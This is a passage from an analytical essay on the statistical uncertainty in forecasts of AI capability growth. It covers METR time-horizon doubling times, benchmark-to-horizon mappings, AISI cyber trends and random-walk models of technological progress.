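If the errors are independent, their variances add. The published interval for the slope implies a standard error of 0.90 doublings after three years. The R² gives rough estimates of the other two errors. About 26 AI models had both scores, so the researchers fitted the map to around 16. Suppose those had an average ability of 2.1 and a standard deviation of 0.35, similar to the well-known AI models in the paper's list. An R² of 0.85 then implies scatter of 0.84 doublings and a standard error of 1.33 doublings for the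 map at an ability of 4.3.

| Errors included | Standard error (doublings) | 95% range for October 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Trend | 0.90 | 2.3 to 27 weeks |
| Trend and map | 1.61 | 0.9 to 70 weeks |
| Trend, map and scatter | 1.81 | 0.7 to 93 weeks |

All three ranges are centred on 7.9 weeks. On these assumptions, the map adds more than twice as much variance as the trend, and leaving it out narrows the range from 6.3 doublings to 3.5. The last row applies to a single AI model whose ability is exactly on the trend.

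Even the range in the second row is probably too narrow. The calculation applies the slope error only from October 2025, but a refitted trend line would pivot around the average date of its data, probably around mid-2024. Applying the slope error from that date would raise the trend's standard error from 0.90 to about 1.3 doublings. The calculation also leaves out any error common to all of METR's time horizons, which would shift the whole map from the index to hours without adding scatter.

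Noise in the ability scores can also bias the map. Random errors spread the scores horizontally, which makes the fitted line too shallow. If each score had a standard error of 0.1, the true slope would be about 9% steeper than the fitted one. At an ability of 4.3, correcting for this would roughly double the horizon.

Map errors have a smaller effect on crossing dates for nearer thresholds. Starting from GPT-5's score in October 2025, the trend reaches a working month around October 2027, close to the September 2027 date from Malo and colleagues. With only the slope error, the 95% range is about June 2027 to March 2028. Including the map error widens the range from about nine months to a year and a half, or about January 2027 to July 2028.

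### When the index changes

Adding benchmarks or AI models to an index can change the scores of models already in it. Anthropic publishes its own version of Epoch's index, which includes internal benchmarks. In *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, a statistical consultant read the scores off Anthropic's chart and fitted a function to predict METR's time horizons from them. The fit had an R² above 0.99 and predicted a horizon of 40.3 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, although METR's longest task takes 30 hours.

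When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8, it calculated the index from 11 evaluations instead of 25, and the earlier scores on the chart changed slightly. The consultant refitted the map in *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI*, and the prediction for Mythos Preview fell 16% to 33.8 hours without any new evidence from METR's tasks. The drop is only a quarter of a doubling, but even an R² of 0.99 doesn't rule out such a shift, because it measures the fit for only one version of the index.

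METR's own test of Mythos Preview does not settle how accurate the prediction was. The first map predicted an 80% horizon of 5.5 hours, and METR measured 3 hours 6 minutes. But METR tested a pre-launch version, while Anthropic's score was for the launch version, which did better on some of the UK AI Security Institute's cybersecurity tests.

A forum forecast from February 2026 was less stable. It added newer benchmarks to Epoch's index to predict the horizons of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex before METR published them. At first Opus 4.6 was far ahead, mainly because it scored high on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that few AI models had done well on. Adding one more model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, lowered the estimated difficulty of ARC-AGI-2 and put GPT-5.3 Codex slightly ahead.

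Gemini 3.1 Pro now had the longest predicted horizon, 11 hours, but METR measured its horizon at only about half that of Opus 4.6. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* warns of the underlying problem. When almost every AI model does badly on a new benchmark, the fit tends to overestimate the benchmark's difficulty, and therefore the capability of the first AI models to do well on it.

Agreement between an index and METR's horizons may be weaker evidence than it appears. Both show faster progress from 2024, but Lewis (2026), in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, suggests that a shared measurement flaw could explain this. Benchmark designers choose tasks with current AI models in mind, so the tests are not independent of the systems they measure. A map between two measures with the same flaw can fit well and still give the wrong horizon.

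### Where the conversion is flat

Epoch's map assumes that every doubling of the time horizon requires the same gain in ability. Nguyen and Fithian replaced that assumption with a flexible curve, f, which gives the average difficulty for AI models of tasks of each human length. This is the curve that is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. To get a time horizon, they read the curve in reverse, looking for the task length whose difficulty matches the AI model's ability. For small errors,

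error in log horizon = error in ability ÷ slope of f

Suppose difficulty normally rises by one unit per doubling of task length, but by only 0.2 units per doubling in the flat region. An ability error of 0.3 units then changes the horizon by 0.3 doublings, or a factor of 1.2, where the curve is normal. In the flat region, the same error changes the horizon by 1.5 doublings, or a factor of 2.8, so an AI model with a true horizon of 8 minutes could be measured at anywhere from 3 to 23 minutes.

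The same ability error affects crossing dates much more evenly. If ability rises by two units a year, an error of 0.3 units moves the date by about two months, whether or not the threshold is in the flat region. A flat region makes the horizon on a given date hard to predict, but AI models pass through it quickly. In this example they go from 2 to 30 minutes in less than five months, while the same number of doublings elsewhere takes almost two years.

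The flat region made Nguyen and Fithian's estimates differ substantially from METR's for six AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Some of their estimates are outside METR's original 95% intervals. METR's bootstrap cannot represent this error, because it fits the same type of curve in every redraw.

They also plotted the AI models' abilities without converting them to human time. After a change of units, these abilities matched METR's published log horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than their own horizons did. METR's trend may therefore be a better measure of ability than of the length of task an AI model can complete. If so, a forecaster could learn from its steady doubling how fast ability is growing, but would still need f to convert ability into hours.

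That curve ends at 30 hours, the length of METR's longest tasks. Nguyen and Fithian drew a hypothetical extension beyond one day to show that the curve could become unusually flat or steep again. On Epoch's trend and map, ability reaches the 30-hour level around the end of 2026. The forecast for 2028 therefore depends on almost two years of growth along a part of the curve that nobody has observed.

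The table shows how much this could matter if the slope changed at 30 hours and Epoch's ability trend continued.

| Difficulty per doubling beyond 30 hours | Horizon in October 2028 | Date of one working month |
|---|---|---|
| Half as much | 351 weeks | Spring 2027 |
| Same as before | 7.9 weeks | October 2027 |
| Twice as much | 1.2 weeks | August 2028 |

The horizon varies by a factor of almost 300, while the crossing date varies by about 15 months. A working month is only 2.5 doublings beyond METR's longest task, so a different slope changes the date less. For thresholds of many working years, the dates would also differ widely.

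### Testing two-step forecasts

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, tested whether using an intermediate ability score improves forecasts. They compared six methods on 38 AI models and six benchmarks. Two methods predicted benchmark scores directly from the release date or the computing power used in training. The other four first predicted a general ability score and then used an S-curve to convert it to a benchmark score.

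One of these measures was the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two AI models. The other was PC-1, a single number that captures most of the variation in scores across benchmarks. For each test, Pimpale and colleagues fitted the methods to older models and predicted the scores of newer frontier models. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) in percentage points.

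| Intermediate measure | Starting from release date | Starting from training compute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5 | 11.9 |
| Elo rating | 9.5 | 19.7 |
| PC-1 | 8.2 | 10.5 |

The extra step improved forecasts that started from the release date. When forecasts started from training compute, it improved those using PC-1 but made those using Elo much worse. Some of the test periods were only two months long, so the results are only weak evidence about forecasts several years ahead. The six benchmarks also tested knowledge, reasoning and following instructions, while the published forecasts are for AI agents.

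For those forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues used release dates and Elo ratings, because almost every leading AI model had a public rating. They predicted that in January 2026 the best systems would score 87% on SWE-bench Verified, and AI models with a simple, uniform setup would score 54%. They also predicted 66% for the best systems on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, and 0.73 on RE-Bench, where 1 is the level of a human expert.

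The SWE-bench forecast for the best systems was probably too high. In August 2025, *tdko's Shortform* put the best score at about 75%. The leading systems scored 79.2% on the leaderboard that Xu and colleagues analysed, which includes the records set during 2025. That is about eight percentage points below the forecast, which is similar to the typical error in the backtest, although the leaderboard may not include every system.

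Pimpale and colleagues had expected their forecast to be too low, if anything, because their method ignored AI models' growing use of computing power to reason before answering. One possible reason for the shortfall is that they assumed a score of 100% was achievable. If some tasks have faulty tests, scores level off below 100%, and a 90% threshold takes longer to reach than the S-curve predicts.

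They also gave dates for reaching fixed scores, with intervals from 10,000 bootstrap samples:

| Benchmark and threshold | Central date | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 90% | March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2027 |
| Cybench, 90% | December 2026 | April 2026 to April 2029 |
| RE-Bench, expert level | December 2026 | August 2025 to May 2033 |

The first two rows are for the best systems. All three intervals extend further after the central date than before it. The SWE-bench interval, for example, runs from five months before to 18 months after.

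The RE-Bench interval is almost eight years wide, compared with two years for SWE-bench. All three forecasts start from the same kind of trend in Elo ratings, so most of the difference probably comes from the second step. Pimpale and colleagues had RE-Bench scores for only eight AI models. They also had to assume a maximum score. They used 1.67, the average of the scores that the benchmark's designers thought achievable on each task.

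## When the trend itself changed: revised doubling times at METR and UK AISI

Most of the forecasts above extend one trend line, and their intervals show how far off that line might be. In the winter of 2025–26, two organisations revised their estimates of the slope. METR found that time horizons had doubled much faster since 2023 than over the whole period since 2019. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, cut its estimate of the doubling time for cybersecurity tasks from 8 months to 4.7.

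### METR's doubling times by starting year

The table gives METR's January 2026 estimates, with 95% intervals where METR published them. The last column is calculated from the 320-minute horizon METR measured for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. Reaching 167 hours from there takes 4.97 doublings, each assumed to take the new suite's doubling time.

| AI models released since | First suite | New suite | Date of one working month |
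|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 195.8 days (162–223) | 196.5 days | July 2028 |
| 2023 | 165.3 days (129–211) | 130.8 days (107–161) | September 2027 |
| 2024 | 108.9 days | 88.6 days | February 2027 |

On the new suite, the trend grows by a factor of 3.6 per year when measured since 2019, 7 since 2023 and 17 since 2024. The resulting crossing dates span about 18 months, although all three projections start from the same AI model and the same measurement. Applying the published doubling-time interval of 107 to 161 days in the same way gives May 2027 to February 2028, a range of nine months. The choice of starting year therefore shifts the date over a range twice as wide as the published interval does.

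These estimates predate METR's March correction, which lowered Claude Opus 4.5's horizon to 4.9 hours and so delays the three dates by 11 to 24 days. The correction also made the trend slightly shallower. If the reduction grew steadily from zero in early 2023 to 20% in late 2025, the doubling time since 2023 would rise from 131 to about 137 days.

Newer AI models have offset this. When METR added Claude Opus 4.6 on 20 February, its estimated doubling time since 2023 was 122.6 days (99.6 to 149.1), according to akimakimov in *AGI Progress Journal*. Metavert gives the later, corrected figure as 129 days. New data and the correction have moved the estimate by about eight days, while starting the trend in 2019 instead of 2023 moves it by 66.

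Fitting the trend to a very short window gives extreme results. akimakimov also fitted the latest six months alone and got a doubling time of 45.5 days. At that pace, starting from Claude Opus 4.5, the time horizon would have reached one working month in July 2026, but METR had measured nothing close to that by then under its standard scoring.

The next revision may also be hard to interpret. Newsroom America reports that METR's November 2026 update found some capabilities still improving exponentially, but also added more open-ended tasks. A change in the doubling time can therefore come from the new tasks as well as from the AI models.

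### Why the long trend hardly moved

The 2025 forecast gave an interval of 166 to 240 days for the doubling time since 2019. The new long-run figure of 196.5 days is inside that interval, but both of the recent figures are outside it. They can fall outside because the interval describes the average pace since 2019. METR's bootstrap redraws the tasks but not the starting year, so it cannot show how much the pace varied within the period. The new long-run fit also reuses the earlier horizons for the three oldest AI models, which makes it more likely to agree with the old fit.

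A least-squares line averages the growth rates within its window, but it does not weight them equally. If AI models come out evenly over L years, growth at time t gets a weight of

6t(L − t)/L³

The slope of the fitted line is a weighted average of the growth rates across the window, with weights that are largest in the middle and fall to zero at both ends. In a seven-year series, growth in the final year gets only 5.5% of the weight, although that year is 14% of the period. The line therefore responds slowly to a recent change in pace.

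Suppose horizons grow by 1.2 doublings a year for four years and then by 2.8 doublings a year for three. A line fitted to the whole series rises by 1.83 doublings a year, a doubling time of 200 days. Its R² is 0.96, even though the growth rate more than doubled. By the end, the series is 1.6 doublings above the line. A forecaster who extends the line therefore starts with a horizon about a third of its actual length and uses a growth rate that is a third too low.

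A shorter window removes this bias but makes the slope noisier. Suppose four AI models come out each year and scatter about the trend by 0.6 doublings. A fit to the last three years then estimates the current rate with a standard error of 0.20 doublings a year, well below the seven-year line's error of 0.97. A fit to the last year alone has a standard error of 1.07, so it is no better than the seven-year line.

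The forecaster doesn't know when the pace changed. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds a 40% acceleration in METR's horizons in October 2024 and a 90% acceleration in Epoch's own capability index in April 2024. Korenblit's two-segment fit puts the change in early 2024. A forecaster who tries many dates and keeps the one that fits best will usually find an apparent change in pace, even in a series with constant growth.

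The choice of starting year also seemed to matter much less in early 2025. When Kwa and colleagues left out their shortest tasks, they found that growth from 2023 to 2025 was within 11% of the rate since 2019. On the new suite, growth since 2023 is 50% faster than the long-run rate.

Some of the apparent speed-up could come from the flat region in Nguyen and Fithian's difficulty curve, between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, which leading AI models crossed in 2023 and 2024. The flat region cannot explain the speed-up in 2025, because the seven AI models in the earlier example all had horizons of an hour or more, and the trend across them had a doubling time of 112 days.

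### AISI's cyber series

AISI measures time horizons on self-contained tasks in which an AI model has to find and exploit a security weakness, and reports them at 80% success. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a horizon of 16 minutes.

In November 2025 AISI estimated a doubling time of 8 months, and the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* repeated that figure for "some cyber tasks". By February 2026 AISI had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, according to its post *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The newer figure covers only the period since late 2024, when developers began releasing reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The post gives no starting date for the older figure, so the change may be partly due to measuring a different period.

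Another cyber series shows how much the estimated doubling time can depend on the period measured. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, tested ten security professionals and applied METR's method. It found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

AISI resampled tasks and attempts 1,000 times to calculate an interval for each AI model's horizon. Its range for the doubling time, 4.1 to 5.0 months, comes instead from leaving out one AI model at a time. AISI takes this as evidence that the trend does not depend on a single model.

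That range is not a confidence interval, and it is much too narrow to serve as one. A method called the jackknife converts such results to a standard error:

√((n − 1)/n × Σ(Dᵢ − D̄)²)

Here n is the number of AI models, Dᵢ is the doubling time without AI model i, and D̄ is the average of the Dᵢ. Even if only the two most extreme omissions changed the estimate, the standard error would be about 0.6 months. The 95% interval would then be roughly 3.5 to 5.9 months, more than twice as wide as the leave-one-out range.

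Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both the 8-month and the 4.7-month trend. Starting from Claude Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes in September 2025, the 4.7-month trend gives a horizon of about 40 minutes by April 2026. Mythos Preview, however, passed every attempt at all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more, and GPT-5.5 passed every attempt at five of the six. Sonnet 4.5 may have been below the trend, but the gap is still large.

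These results show the direction of the change better than its size. AISI's longest task takes 12 hours, which is too short to show where the two AI models begin to fail, so the upper limits of their intervals are very high. The long tasks also have few timed human attempts. AISI limits each model attempt to 2.5 million tokens, which keeps results comparable over time but lowers the scores. Without the limit, success rates are too high for AISI to calculate a horizon.

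AISI's simulated attacks on small company networks provide further evidence of a real advance. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed one that no AI model had completed before, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI nevertheless says it is unclear whether the two AI models are an isolated break from the trend or part of a faster one, and that its evidence does not show when AI will reach any particular threshold.

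### Shocks that fade and shocks that last

Whether one unusually good AI model should change a forecast depends on how later models perform. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) compares two statistical models of a technology that improves exponentially. In both, y is the logarithm of the technology's performance or cost, and μ is the average change in y per year.

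- **Fixed line:** y(t) = y(0) + μt + e(t)
- **Random walk with drift:** y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

The errors e and n are independent from year to year. On the fixed line, each error affects only its own year, so progress returns to the line. In the random walk, each year starts where the last one ended, so an error carries over to every later year.

Suppose an AI model comes out one doubling above the trend. If the trend is a fixed line, the model's successors should be back near that line, and the crossing date hardly changes. If progress follows a random walk instead, the successors start one doubling higher, so the crossing date comes a full doubling time earlier.

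Both kinds of error probably occur in AI data. If the benchmark's tasks happened to suit one AI model, they may not suit the next one as well. Developers can keep using a better training method for later models, so its effect should last.

Farmer and Lafond derive the error of a random-walk forecast in three steps:

1. The forecast for τ years ahead is the latest value plus τ times the estimated drift. The drift estimate is the average of the last m yearly changes. If yearly shocks have a standard deviation of K, its variance is K²/m.
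2. Over τ years, an error in the drift is multiplied by τ, so it contributes K²τ²/m to the variance of the forecast.
3. The τ future shocks are independent of each other and of the past. They add K²τ.

The total variance is

K²(τ + τ²/m)

With yearly shocks of 0.6 doublings, six years of data and a four-year forecast, the forecast variance is 0.36 × (4 + 16/6) = 2.4, which gives a standard deviation of 1.55 doublings. By comparison, a regression line through 12 points spread evenly over the same six years, with a scatter of 0.6 doublings, has a standard error of 0.67 doublings four years ahead.

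| Years ahead | Random walk | Regression line | New AI model, scattered about the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 1.55 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| 8 | 2.59 | 1.03 | 1.19 |

The random walk predicts an actual value, so the last column is the fairer comparison. One year ahead, the random walk is slightly more precise because it starts from the latest result, but its errors then grow much faster. Future shocks account for 60% of its variance at four years, and more past data cannot reduce them.

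If horizons grow by two doublings a year, dividing the standard error in doublings by that rate gives a standard error for the crossing date of about nine months for the random walk and four months for the regression line. The forecaster also has to estimate K from only six yearly changes, so the correct multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.57 instead of 1.96. This widens the four-year interval from about 3.0 to 4.0 doublings on either side.

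### Tests on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, DNA sequencing and many chemicals. Year by year in each cost series, they used the five most recent yearly changes to forecast the following years, then compared the forecasts with the actual costs. This gave 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. They divided each error by the technology's estimated K so they could combine results from technologies that improve at very different speeds.

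The errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. The best-fitting explanation was that shocks tend to come in runs, so a year of fast progress is more likely to be followed by another. In the statistical model that matched the errors, successive yearly changes have a correlation of 0.45. That correlation raises the standard deviation in the four-year example from 1.55 to 1.97 doublings.

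Farmer and Lafond's forecast errors include the effects of any sudden changes in trend, though they did not model such changes separately. They cite earlier studies that found intervals based on the scatter about a fitted line to be too narrow. In their own forecast for solar panels, the trend implied a fall in price of about 80% between 2013 and 2030, but they still gave a probability of about 5% that the price would be higher in 2030 than in 2013.

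Forecasting from a variable other than time may not avoid the problem. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares forecasts based on time with forecasts based on cumulative production. In the vast majority of cases, both missed in the same direction and by a similar amount. Forecasts of AI progress based on training compute could have the same weakness.

The size of the shocks matters more than any of these refinements, and 0.6 doublings is only an assumption. In Farmer and Lafond's data, technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks. Their fitted relation would give shocks of about 1.4 doublings a year for a technology improving as fast as METR's long-run trend. This suggests that 0.6 could be too low, but 1.4 should not be taken as an estimate, because METR's trend is much faster than that of any technology they studied and costs may behave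 differently from benchmark results.

### What a close fit can show

The long trend is the best argument for a fixed trend line. The doubling time since 2019 was 196 days on both task suites, and METR's original fit had an R² of at least 0.96. METR also reports that an exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbolic curve, whose doubling time would have shrunk. If large shocks accumulated, we might expect the horizons to drift away from any single line.

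However, a random walk with strong drift also stays close to a line fitted afterwards, because the line is fitted to the path the walk happened to take. Over L years, the walk's average squared distance from that line is about K²L/15. With yearly shocks of K = 0.6 doublings over six years, the typical distance is 0.38 doublings. If growth averages two doublings a year, R² is about 0.99. By the same calculation, an R² of 0.96 for METR's first series is compatible with yearly shocks of about one doubling.

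Later results are a better test. The leading AI models released after the 2025 forecast were all above its trend line, by a growing margin. If errors were independent about a fixed line, models should have fallen on both sides of it. The new task suite probably explains only part of the gap, so these results favour lasting shocks or a faster trend over a fixed line.

Older data can still improve the forecast. If the average growth rate is constant, a longer series gives a better estimate of it, even when shocks have lasting effects. Farmer and Lafond found that forecast errors fell as they extended the window from 4 to 16 yearly changes. Their results support taking the starting level from the newest AI models and the growth rate from the whole series. This method gives the July 2028 date in the table's first row.

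A random walk gives that date a much wider interval. With seven years of data and yearly shocks of 0.6 doublings, the 95% range is about May 2027 to October 2029. This includes the September 2027 date from the trend since 2023, but not the February 2027 date from the trend since 2024. With shocks of one doubling, the range is July 2026 to August 2030. This includes both dates, so the difference between them could be ordinary variation around one long-run pace.

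### A step or a steeper slope

The random walk still assumes a constant average growth rate. If that rate can also change, forecast errors grow even faster. Suppose that at the start of each year the rate randomly rises or falls by 0.3 doublings per year. In a four-year forecast, a change in the first year affects all four years, a change in the second affects three, and so on. The added variance is 0.09 × (16 + 9 + 4 + 1) = 2.7, more than the 2.4 from the constant-drift example. Farmer and Lafond found no strong evidence of such rapid error growth in their 53 technologies, but AI may be different if AI models speed up the research that produces their successors.

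A one-time jump in capability can at first look like a lasting increase in the rate of progress. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that Claude Opus 4.6's estimated horizon was twice that of the previous leader, released two months earlier. Because the interval around that estimate is wide, he concludes that the apparent acceleration could be real or a statistical artefact.

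The difference between a one-off gain and faster growth matters more for distant thresholds. With five doublings to go at 131 days each, a one-off gain of one doubling brings the crossing date forward by 131 days, while growth twice as fast brings it forward by about 327. With ten doublings to go, the one-off gain still brings the date forward by 131 days, but the faster growth brings it forward by 655.

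METR examined this question at Anthropic in late 2026, using test scores for the company's public and internal AI models. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the trend became about twice as steep around October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. A threshold 12 months away at the old pace would be about six months away at the new one, with a range of four to nine months.

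The result depends partly on which AI models are in the sample. According to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the public models alone could be read as showing one jump at Claude Mythos Preview and no other change in pace. The newer internal models make that reading hard to sustain. METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research, but outsiders cannot fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the figure.

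A real acceleration can also be temporary. *METR time horizons now 10x year* estimates that horizons now grow about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It attributes the difference to reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and forecasts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once this training uses a sizable share of computing budgets.

If time horizons grow tenfold a year from Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes, they will reach a working month in May 2027. If growth returned to threefold a year at the start of 2027, they would reach it around the end of October. A forecaster who expected this slowdown should keep the higher starting level and change only the slope, because the earlier gains would remain.
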